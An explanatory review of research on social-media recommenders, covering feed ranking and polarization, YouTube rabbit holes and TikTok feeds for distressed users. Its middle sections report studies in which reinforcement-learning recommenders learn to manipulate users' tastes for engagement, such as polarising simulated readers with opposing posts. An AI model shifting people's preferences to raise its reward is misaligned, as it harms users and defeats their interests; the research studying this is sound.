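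Some effects of ranked feeds may also cancel each other out. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained fewer uncivil posts than the ranked feed but more political and untrustworthy ones. If incivility and political content both make people dislike the other side, switching feeds could leave their feelings unchanged. The results of broad changes are also hard to predict. Showing people more content from the other side reduced polarization in some experiments and increased it in others.

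*Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms*, a 2023 review, suggests that digital media may increase perceived polarization more than actual polarization. This would fit with the experiment reported by Northwestern University, in which ranking changed what people thought of others but not how they behaved, and with the feed-switching experiments, which found no effect on affective polarization. But people who wrongly believe that the other side hates them may come to dislike it in return, and an experiment lasting a few weeks could miss this.

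### How much do these effects matter?

The effects on any one person are small. Nobody would notice a change of two points out of 100 in themselves. Piccardi and his co-authors compare it to about three years of growth in hostility between American parties. The comparison partly reflects how slowly national averages move, and it doesn't mean that the effect keeps growing at that rate, which would produce more than 150 years' worth of change in a year. Nobody knows whether the effect would build up, level off or fade, because the researchers changed the feeds for only a week and ran their final survey a day later.

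A small average effect can still matter on a platform with many users. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that about 21% of American adults say they use X, which would be more than 50 million people. She adds that journalists and politicians carry discussions from X into the news. But Gauthier and colleagues found the effect in people who start using the ranked feed, and most users are already on it. The results are consistent with the ranking having influenced these existing users earlier, though the experiment couldn't observe this.

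All the evidence on attitudes comes from surveys, so participants might have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. This is unlikely to explain the results of Piccardi and colleagues. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, participants knew that their feeds would change but not whether they would see more hostile posts or fewer, and 74% said afterwards that they had noticed no effect. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people knew which feed they were using but not what the researchers expected to find. Guessing also doesn't easily explain why their answers about Ukraine changed only when they switched feeds in one direction.

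The results may not hold outside the United States or on other platforms. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment more than six months after Elon Musk bought Twitter and about a year before he endorsed Trump, and they say the effects may depend on who owns a platform. Musk's ownership can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before he bought the company. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the ranking promotes whatever political content is most engaging, which in this case was more conservative. If he is right, the same kind of ranking could push users to the left in a country where left-wing activists attract the most engagement.

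## Can a recommender learn to change its users' preferences?

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that results from what the system has shown them. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that a ranked feed can change people's opinions, whether or not anyone intends it to. Some shifts would also raise a recommender's score. If people with a taste for outrage click more than people with varied interests, a system scored on future clicks does better when more of its users develop that taste. The concern is that a recommender could learn to encourage such shifts by trial and error, without any engineer asking for it.

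### One click or many

A recommender can gain from a preference shift only if its score includes what happens afterwards. Suppose a system shows a user one post today and one tomorrow. Varied content has a 0.5 chance of a click on each day. Sensational content has only a 0.4 chance today, but it gives the user a taste for more and raises tomorrow's chance to 0.8. (The numbers are invented.)

| Content | Chance of a click today | Chance tomorrow | Expected clicks in total |
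|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sensational | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A system that considers only today picks varied content, which scores 0.5 against 0.4 for sensational content. A system that plans for both days picks sensational content, because its two-day total is 1.2 against 1.0 for varied content. Sensational content has the higher total only because it changes the user. If its chance stayed at 0.4 tomorrow, its total would be 0.8, and the planning system would pick varied content.

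Planning systems usually give later rewards less weight. If a click tomorrow counts for a fraction g of a click today, sensational content earns more total reward when 0.4 + 0.8g is greater than 0.5 + 0.5g, or when g is above one third. Even a system that gives today's clicks much more weight than tomorrow's can therefore earn more reward by changing the user's preferences.

Engineers usually build planning systems with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, records the rewards that follow and learns which actions lead to the highest total.

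### What planning systems do to simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained such a system on simulated readers of political news. They were looking for what they call user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned had recommendations not affected preferences. The planning system in the two-day example meets this definition.

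Each simulated user received 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a post from either of the other sources. The researchers assumed that posts from the opposing side make people more partisan, so each such post raised the user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 0.75.

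The system learned to use this rule without being given it. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists could not be polarised in this simulation, and the system showed them what they already liked.

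Showing a strongly left-wing user only left-wing posts would earn about 12 clicks (30 × 0.4) if their tastes never changed. With the chance of a click at its maximum of 0.75, the last 15 posts alone would earn about 11. But a much cruder system earned a similar reward by recommending at random for the first ten posts and then staying with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that their algorithm kept settling on tampering when a safer strategy was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a platform might lose little by ruling tampering out.

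In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured the possible downsides of such a rule. Their simulated users gradually adopted tastes that the feed could satisfy more easily, a pattern taken from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. Users with certain tastes also behaved more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The planning system pushed nearly all users towards one such taste, and the short-sighted system pushed them the same way, but less far.

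The researchers scored the items that users chose by the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They used random recommendations to approximate how tastes might change without a recommender.

| System | Score by current tastes (engagement) | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes after random recommendations |
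|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system got the most engagement, but from items that were, on average, worthless by users' original tastes. The penalised system had to do well on all three scores. Its engagement was 30% lower than the planning system's, but only 8% lower than the short-sighted system's.

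A real platform can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. It predicted tastes almost as well as a model that had the true rules, and a penalty based on it still worked. However, the penalty doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so it discourages a new interest in opera as well as an obsession with outrage.

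### Feedback loops without planning

Making every recommender short-sighted would not fully solve the problem, because companies also choose between recommenders. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system can predict clicks more accurately either by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable. A short-sighted system has no way to learn the second method, so the incentive to use it stays hidden. The researchers tested whether a common training method would reveal this incentive. The method trains several copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

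The researchers first used a simple game in which one move always earns half a point more now but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A short-sighted learner should always choose that move, and with ordinary training it almost always did. When the researchers added selection between copies of the learner, the learners often gave up the immediate gain for the later one, even though each copy still learned only from immediate rewards.

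In a simulated news feed, selection made predictions more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The simulation was designed so that seeing a topic made users more interested in it. The result shows that selection can speed up preference shifts, but not that real users' interests shift this way. Moving copies between groups of users, so that no copy could benefit from changes it had caused, worked in the simple game but not in the news feed.

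Platforms do something similar when they test several versions of a ranking and keep the one with the best results. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that this cycle of retraining and tuning could favour manipulative strategies even on platforms that don't use reinforcement learning. If each version keeps its own group of users for a month, a version that makes its users easier to engage will look better by the end.

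Feedback loops can also change what people read without changing what they want. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026), 1,534 Americans saw ranked lists of ten news articles, and the rankings changed as people responded. One version counted everyone's clicks equally. The other kept separate rankings for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers, and gave an article that someone liked or shared a bonus worth 100 clicks.

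In an earlier test, people with extreme views had liked or shared about half the articles they opened, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else. The second version therefore moved the articles these people chose up the rankings, which more moderate readers on the same side also saw. Left-wing and right-wing readers clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, and 15% to 20% less on centrist ones.

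A simulation in which readers' tastes never changed produced almost the same pattern of clicks. So if a platform's users click on increasingly extreme posts, that alone doesn't show that their preferences have shifted. The experiment changed personalisation and the bonus together, but in the simulations personalisation had the larger effect.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a feedback loop in a large randomised experiment on a real platform. A temporary campaign meant to promote social good changed how users behaved. The recommender learned from this behaviour and adjusted people's feeds, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. The campaign may have changed users' preferences, or it may have revealed interests they already had.

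### Which platforms plan ahead?

Several large platforms have published work on recommenders that plan ahead, and how far ahead they plan varies widely. *LIGE-GR* (Srinivas, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that chooses about ten videos as a set, allowing for the chance that the user stops after each one. The system increased time spent by 1.14% on Instagram Reels and 0.72% on Facebook Video. Over ten videos, it has little opportunity to change someone's tastes and then benefit from the change.

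Researchers at Pinterest have built recommenders that plan over a whole session. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that increased the number of videos people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81% in a live test on a video platform. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes tests on Pinterest's home feed of a recommender rewarded for the engagement that followed its recommendations.

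YouTube has worked on recommenders that plan ahead since at least 2019. One system from that year only selected candidate videos for a separate model to rank, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), and YouTube judged it by watch time. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a live test of another system, which ranked videos by the total engagement it predicted over multiple days.

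YouTube later launched a planning system on its watch page, home page and Shorts (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Learned Ranking Function*). Its main reward is users' satisfaction with what they watch. The first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and an improvement added 0.66%. Using satisfaction should reduce the system's reward for giving people tastes they regret. But the system still has an incentive to shift preferences, because making users easier to please also raises the score.

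The clearest published case of planning across visits comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) trained a system to shorten the time before users open the app again. In training, the gap after a visit 14 sessions ahead counts about half as much as the gap after the current one. After about 100 days, people were opening the app 0.45% more often than under the previous method, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. The system adjusts how much weight the ranking formula gives to eight predicted responses, such as watch time, likes and comments. Because it doesn't pick videos directly, a detailed strategy like the one in the political simulation would be harder to carry out.

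A newer Kuaishou system aims to increase the long-term value of interactions between each user and each creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that the system raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

Spotify, though not a social media platform, is unusually open about trying to change behaviour. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a podcast recommender built on the hypothesis that recommendations work largely by helping people form listening habits.

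These results measure engagement, retention or satisfaction, not whether users' tastes changed. People may return to Kuaishou sooner because its videos suit them better, or because the app has made them want more of what it offers.

### When would this be manipulation?

Changing someone's tastes to gain engagement is not always objectionable. Suppose the second option in the two-day example is a beginner's chess lesson, which is slightly dull today but makes tomorrow's lesson much more appealing. The planning system would choose the lesson for the same reason as the sensational post, yet few people would call this manipulation.

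Intent doesn't distinguish the chess lesson from the sensational post, because both would qualify as intentional under the definition in Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation. They say that a system has intent if people can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, which doesn't require a mind. One way to test for intent, based on the definition of user tampering, is to check whether the system would behave differently if it couldn't change preferences.

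Many definitions of manipulation also require the influence to be hidden. On this view, people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that some manipulation happens in the open. A person can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it. It is also unclear how much users would have to know for the influence not to count as hidden. Most people probably know that their feed is personalised, but not whether it selects posts today to increase their engagement next week.

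Harm seems a more promising test, since sensational content may leave people worse off, while chess content probably won't. But measuring harm means deciding what would have happened otherwise. Researchers could compare a feed with random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app, and might get a different answer each time. If people's politics would have become more extreme anyway, it is hard to say whether a feed that kept them moderate protected them or interfered with them.

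Another criterion for manipulation is whether the influence bypasses reflection. This fits the two-selves model, in which moreish content appeals to the impulsive self without involving the reflective self. But graphic pictures on cigarette packets also work through emotion rather than argument, and many people wouldn't call them manipulation.

The most useful test may be whether users endorse the change. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how they want to behave in future, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking later whether they approve of how they have changed. The earlier answer is especially valuable, because a feed that has changed someone's tastes may also have changed their opinion of the result. A feed would pass this test if it got someone interested in chess after they had asked to learn it, but not if it led someone to read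 more outrage when they had hoped to read less.

### What evidence from real users would settle it?

The simulations show that the incentive can exist and that standard algorithms can learn to act on it. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers decided how users would respond. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing posts polarise people, and the 2022 study of preference shifts deliberately used a setting in which a planning system would act on its incentive. Different assumptions can give different results. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their own preferences, and finds that under some conditions the recommendations eventually stop directly affecting their opinions.

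Learning to change tastes is also harder on a real platform than in a 30-step simulation. Cai and colleagues explain that return visits depend on many things outside the app, such as news events and the day of the week, and that the reward often arrives hours or days after the recommendation. A shift in taste that took months would be even harder to trace to particular posts. But Kuaishou has enough users to detect retention changes of a few hundredths of a percentage point, so it could pick up signals far too weak for most researchers to see.

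All media change people's tastes. Radio stations make songs popular by repeating them, and newspapers get readers interested in trials they had never heard of. Evidence that tastes change while people use a feed therefore would not show that the recommender had learned to change them. A planning recommender would differ from other media if it chose posts for each person that engaged them less today in order to make them easier to engage later.

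A platform could test this by randomly assigning new users to a short-sighted or a planning system for at least six months, with the same posts available to both. A third group with a chronological feed would show how much tastes change without either system. In every group, the platform should choose a small share of posts at random. Responses to these posts would measure taste more fairly than responses to the rest of the feed, because these posts don't depend on the ranking.

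Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users in all three groups click on 10% of the random sensational posts at the start. If after six months they click on 16% with the planning system, 11% with the short-sighted one and 10% with the chronological feed, planning has probably added about five percentage points. Moving everyone to the same feed afterwards would show whether the difference lasts, and surveys before and after would show whether people welcomed it. If the groups responded alike throughout, that would be strong evidence against the concern, at least for that system.

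The platform would also have to find out why the planning system chose its posts. Its engineers could look for posts with low predicted engagement now and high predicted engagement later, then retrain the system on simulated users whose tastes can't change. If it stopped choosing those posts, it had probably been choosing them for their effect on users' tastes.

YouTube already collects some of the data needed to answer this question. Wu and colleagues report that its ranking system occasionally moves a random candidate video to the top of the list so that engineers can check its predictions. The candidates have passed an earlier selection, so they are not a random sample of YouTube's videos. But comparing how the same people respond to them over several months, under different ranking systems, would be a good start.

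## Do recommendations lead people towards extremist content?

The best-known claim about preference shifts is that YouTube turns ordinary viewers into extremists. Supposedly, someone watches a political video, the recommender offers a slightly more extreme one, and many clicks later the person is watching white supremacists. People call this a rabbit hole. The term also covers runs of self-harm or dieting videos, but most of the research has been about politics.

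Recommendations lead people towards extremism only if they end up with more extreme material than they would have chosen alone, so researchers can't test the claim without knowing what people would have chosen. Suppose the videos YouTube recommends to someone average 6 on a scale from 0 (moderate) to 10 (extreme). Those recommendations pull the person towards the extreme if they would have chosen videos averaging 4, but have a moderating effect if they would have chosen videos averaging 8.

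People in an echo chamber stay among views they already hold. Someone who watches the same conservative news channel every night for ten years may be in one without ever moving to anything more extreme.

### Three ways to test the claim

Many researchers study YouTube with audit accounts, which watch chosen videos and record what the platform recommends next. These accounts can't show what a real person would have watched without the recommendations. According to *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023), some audit accounts also watch far more extreme content than any real user does. Most of the studies in Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022) did not take personalisation into account.

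Browsing records show what real people watch, including the few who watch extremist channels heavily. But they usually leave out the recommendations people ignored, and they can't show what someone would have watched on a site without recommendations.

Randomised experiments can show cause and effect, but they tend to last minutes rather than months, and researchers can't ethically try to radicalise participants.

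### The warnings and the commenters

In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She had noticed that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, videos of Hillary Clinton led to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging led to ultramarathons. Earlier that year, YouTube had said that recommendations accounted for 70% of viewing time.

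*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) was the first large study to look for a path towards extremist content. It compared ordinary media channels with three political communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcasters who discussed subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" drew on white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, and the "Alt-right" openly supported ideas such as a white ethnostate.

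The researchers used more than 72 million comments to follow people from one community to another. Among the people they could trace who had commented only on the two milder communities in 2017, about 12% commented on an Alt-right video the next year, compared with roughly 5% of those who had commented only on media channels. About 40% of those commenting on Alt-right channels in 2018 had commented only on the milder communities in an earlier year.

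This is good evidence that people moved towards more extreme channels, but not that recommendations caused this. People who were already drifting to the far right might well have started with the milder channels.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated people clicking on them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel and following five recommendations for other channels, the simulated users came across an Alt-right channel about 4% of the time. When they followed recommendations for videos instead, the figure was about 0.05%. The video figure was probably too high, because the simulation ignored the more than three-quarters of video recommendations that led outside the channels in the study. But the recommendations weren't personalised, and personalisation might have made Alt-right videos easier to reach.

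In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) analysed the recommendations on nearly 800 political channels and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that YouTube discouraged viewers from visiting radical channels and favoured mainstream media. Their data didn't include personalised recommendations either.

### YouTube changes its system

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* says criticism had been building since the 2016 election. YouTube later said that people were spending 50% less time on borderline videos and harmful misinformation they reached through recommendations. By December it put the reduction at 70%, but that figure covered only recommendations from channels that viewers did not subscribe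 to.

The change makes it almost impossible for later studies to test whether Tufekci's warning was right at the time, because nobody outside YouTube can rebuild the 2018 system. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues analysed comments dating back to 2006, but they collected their recommendations several months after YouTube's announcement.

### Who watches extremist channels?

In 2021, Homa Hosseinmardi and other researchers published a study of Americans' browsing records that tested whether YouTube was radicalising people. If it was, they reasoned, its users should watch more radical content there than their reading elsewhere would suggest. The University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* reports instead that people's tastes on and off YouTube were strongly correlated, and that viewing of radical videos didn't increase, on average, over time or during long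 sessions.

Those records did not include the recommendations people saw. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension in the second half of 2020. It recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them. The researchers used experts' lists to identify 290 extremist channels, such as that of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke, and 322 "alternative" ones, a broad group that included Joe Rogan's podcast.

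Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 15% watched one from an alternative channel. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of the views.

Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes, adding one condition at a time:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
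|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Such visits were very rare, at one in 10,000, but the 3% of participants who made them is not a negligible share. About 1% of participants made a visit that ended at an extremist channel. If that held for all American adults, more than two million people would have followed such a recommendation within a few months. Most of them probably watched only a video or two, since non-subscribers who watched extremist channels averaged about two seconds a week on them.

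The last two conditions also exclude anyone who had subscribed because of an earlier recommendation. If YouTube led someone to the far right in 2017, they would appear in the 2020 data as a subscriber who had sought the videos out. Chen and her co-authors acknowledge this and describe their figures as a lower bound. The extension also missed viewing on phones.

### Comparing real viewers with their copies

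The 2023 study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues came closer to measuring what recommendations add. The researchers took the viewing histories of 125 users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from it, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. Of the other three, which the researchers called "counterfactual bots", one always played the top recommendation beside the current video, one picked at random from that list, and one picked at random from the homepage.

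The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was small for users with centrist histories and grew with the amount of far-right content in the history. For the account that always played the top recommendation, each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003 points on the researchers' partisanship scale. Twenty such videos would widen it by about 0.06 points, or three-quarters of a standard deviation.

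In another test, accounts with a history of watching far-right videos switched to moderate ones. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar recommendations after 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

This is strong evidence that YouTube doesn't push passive viewers steadily to the right. It is weaker evidence about what people would watch on YouTube without a recommender, because the real users had presumably found some of their far-right videos through recommendations. A person can also pick the most extreme video from a mostly moderate list, which a bot choosing at random will rarely do. So the recommender could help people find extreme videos even though its average recommendation is more moderate than what they watch.

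Accounts that always watch partisan videos see slightly more extreme ones over time. In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon and colleagues, 2023), the average slant for very right-wing accounts rose from 0.77 to 0.79 as they followed recommendations, on a scale where 1 is the furthest right, and the average for very left-wing accounts went from −0.75 to −0.79. The changes were statistically significant but tiny.

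### Do slanted recommendations change people's opinions?

A feed of increasingly extreme videos would radicalise people only if the videos changed their minds. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 8,883 Americans, using a copy of YouTube's interface filled with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

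In three of the four experiments, participants watched a video and then chose up to four more, each time from a list of four recommendations. For some participants, two recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched and two disagreed, while for others three agreed and one disagreed. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before watching and immediately afterwards, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

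The slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. But most effects on opinion were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum wage experiments, where slanted lists made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 points and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05 points.

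The fourth experiment tested rabbit holes directly. Its 1,032 participants could not choose their videos, and watched a sequence about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increasingly extreme sequences had no detectable effect. Moderates' opinions did depend on whether the videos were liberal or conservative, so the experiment could detect persuasion.

These results make it unlikely that slightly more one-sided recommendations quickly change most people's views on familiar issues. They are weaker evidence about extremism, because participants watched for an average of 23 minutes and the two kinds of list differed by one video in four. For ethical reasons, Liu and colleagues also avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, and people may have less settled opinions on a conspiracy theory that is new to them than on gun control.

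### The 2026 study of echo chambers and rabbit holes

In June 2026 a blog post, *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes*, reported that rabbit holes on YouTube are real but don't lead to extremism. The post described *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026), published that month in the journal *Political Communication*. The data are from autumn 2020, when 1,639 American YouTube users logged into their own accounts and started from one of 24 videos. Some then clicked on whichever recommendation interested them most, while others followed a rule, such as always clicking on the second one.

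When participants chose videos for themselves, YouTube showed Republicans somewhat more conservative videos than it showed other people. The difference disappeared when participants followed a rule instead. Brown and colleagues conclude that users' choices were the main cause of the mild echo chambers they found.

In both groups, the recommendations closely matched the politics of the current video, and the last two videos influenced them most. Brown and colleagues call this a "content rabbit hole". They reserve the term "radicalization pathway" for recommendations that become both narrower and more extreme, and they found no evidence of these on average. The recommendations became narrower, but they drifted towards moderately conservative videos whatever the user's politics.

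The team appears to have reversed its finding because it changed what it meant by "rabbit holes". In a 2022 version of the paper, the team reported no evidence that many people went down rabbit holes, meaning paths to ideologically extreme content. The published paper reports strong evidence of rabbit holes, but uses the term for runs of similar videos. A headline that researchers have found rabbit holes on YouTube could therefore be accurate without being about extremism.

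A drift towards moderately conservative videos also fits the counterfactual bot results, because it would make a far-right viewer's recommendations more moderate and move a liberal's to the right. Other audits disagree about the direction. One that used 360 bots is titled *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, while *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports a Republican skew. The platform, the year and the way researchers score videos could all affect the result.

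Most of this evidence also comes from the United States, where researchers usually place videos on a single left-right scale. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), a study of YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign, points out that France's five political groupings make it easier to tell whether a recommender favours one side or the extremes in general.

### How a small group could be drawn in unnoticed

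An average effect near zero is compatible with serious harm to a few people. If recommendations pushed 1% of viewers a dramatic 0.3 points towards an extreme on Liu and colleagues' scale and didn't affect anyone else, the average would move by only 0.003 points. The first three experiments could reliably detect average effects of 0.02 to 0.04 points, so they would have missed this one. The largest of them analysed 2,715 people, so only about 27 would be in the affected group. Liu and colleagues looked for stronger effects by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none, but they say they can't rule out a small, highly susceptible group.

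Chen and her co-authors give the most detailed description of the people who watch extremist channels. Many of these viewers had already expressed strong resentment towards women and Black people two years earlier. Hostile sexism predicted viewing better than racial resentment did. The researchers measured hostile sexism by asking, for example, whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain of discrimination. Their model predicts that an otherwise typical person with the lowest hostile sexism score would watch extremist channels for about five seconds a week, and one with the highest score for 51 minutes.

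Just under half of the views of extremist channels followed a visit to a site outside YouTube, and 9% followed a visit to a fringe social network such as Gab or 4chan. Of the recommendations shown beside extremist videos, 41% led to another extremist channel. YouTube therefore made it easy for viewers to continue, even if it had rarely introduced them to the material.

The survey that measured these people's resentment dates from late 2018, when many could already have spent years watching recommended videos, so it cannot show whether they were extremists before they started using YouTube. To find out who is drawn to extremist videos, researchers would have to follow people from before they first watched one and record what led them to it.

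These studies also leave out the people who make the videos. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) describes a growing view that online extremism depends on both supply and demand. If a recommender rewards creators for more extreme videos, they will make more of them, which people can then find through searches and links as well as recommendations. An experiment with a fixed set of videos can't detect this increase.

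### Do the results apply to short videos?

The YouTube results may not apply to TikTok, Instagram Reels or YouTube's own Shorts. In the study by Brown and colleagues, partisan differences appeared only when people picked from a list. A short-video feed has no list, so the recommender has more control over what people see. Subscriptions and links from other sites, which brought many of Chen and colleagues' participants to extremist channels, probably matter less there. The browser extension and the histories behind the counterfactual bots also did not cover viewing on phones, where people watch most short videos.

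Liu and colleagues compare their fourth experiment to YouTube Shorts because participants watched whatever video came next. They found no effect on participants' opinions, which is somewhat reassuring, but they had chosen the videos in advance, so the result can't show what a real short-video feed would select.

*Normalizing toxicity* gives more cause for concern on that question. Its researchers set up accounts imitating four types of young user and recorded what appeared on their "For You" pages. Over five days, the share of misogynistic content rose from 13% to 56%. Early videos often sympathised with loneliness or offered self-improvement advice, while later ones increasingly expressed anger and blame. The share rose especially steeply for the account built around loneliness and the one built around radical views, and kept rising over the full seven days. On the other two accounts, softer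 material began to replace the openly misogynistic videos after day five.

The account with radical views may have received roughly what such a user would have looked for anyway. The lonely account's results are more troubling, because a user who is interested in videos about loneliness hasn't asked for misogyny. But the audit can't show what a lonely teenager would have watched without the recommender. Researchers could find out by adapting the counterfactual bots to short videos. The bots would copy real teenagers' viewing histories, including how long they spent on each video, and then watch whatever the feed recommended.

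## What do feeds show people who are already vulnerable?

A feed can show an unhappy person many unhappy videos without any information about that person's mood. Suppose a girl who has fallen out with her friends pauses on a video about loneliness. The system records a longer view than usual and raises its estimate of how long she will watch similar videos, so it ranks them higher and shows her more of them. She watches some of these, which confirms the estimate. The same thing can happen when someone with an eating disorder stops at a video of a very thin body, whether out of envy, worry or disgust.

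A modest difference in watching time is enough to start this loop. In a simplified model, each kind of video gets the same share of the next session as it had of the watching time in the last one. If sad videos make up a share s of the feed, and the user watches them for twice as long as other videos, then:

next share = 2s / (1 + s)

The share of sad videos rises from 5% to about 10%, 17%, 30%, 46% and 63% over the next five sessions, even though the user behaves the same way throughout. Real feeds are more complicated because platforms also promote popular videos and try to limit repetition.

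### A search for help or a wish for more?

Watch time does not show whether someone hopes to recover or wants company in feeling hopeless. Search terms provide more information, but "depression help" and "I feel depressed" are about the same topic, so a system that matches people to topics may respond to both in the same way.

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, tested whether TikTok distinguishes between users who express distress and users who look for help. They ran 30 new accounts with American internet addresses for the first seven days of January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases that express distress, such as "why do I feel so lonely and empty?" The other half searched for "depression help" and "mental health advice". Each account watched 14 of the search results, then scrolled through 40 videos a day on the "For You"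 page.

An AI model checked whether each video was about mental health. Engaged accounts stayed on those videos for 25 seconds longer than the standard seven. Avoidant accounts skipped them after seven seconds and lingered on everything else, while passive accounts gave every video six to eight seconds. The model also labelled videos as potentially harmful if they might normalise harmful behaviour, spread misinformation or make distress worse. These were the average shares of all the videos each group saw, including the search results:

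| Later behaviour | First search | About mental health | Potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45.3% | 27.2% |
| Engaged | Help | 45.4% | 17.8% |
| Passive | Distress | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| Passive | Help | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Avoidant | Help | 10.9% | 8.8% |

The accounts' behaviour after searching affected their feeds much more than what they had searched for. Among engaged accounts, searching for help did not reduce the amount of mental-health content, but it cut the potentially harmful share by about a third. Accounts that searched for help and then lingered still got more than one potentially harmful video in every six.

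The paper's appendix also gives a much higher harmful share for engaged accounts, 42.4%, supposedly for feed videos only. That is hard to reconcile with the same accounts' average of 22.5% for all videos, because about 95% of those videos came from the feed. The 22.5% figure fits the other results better.

The most common "potentially harmful" videos either encouraged people to diagnose themselves or offered "toxic positivity", which dismisses real distress with cheerful slogans. Videos about suicide and self-harm were slightly less common.

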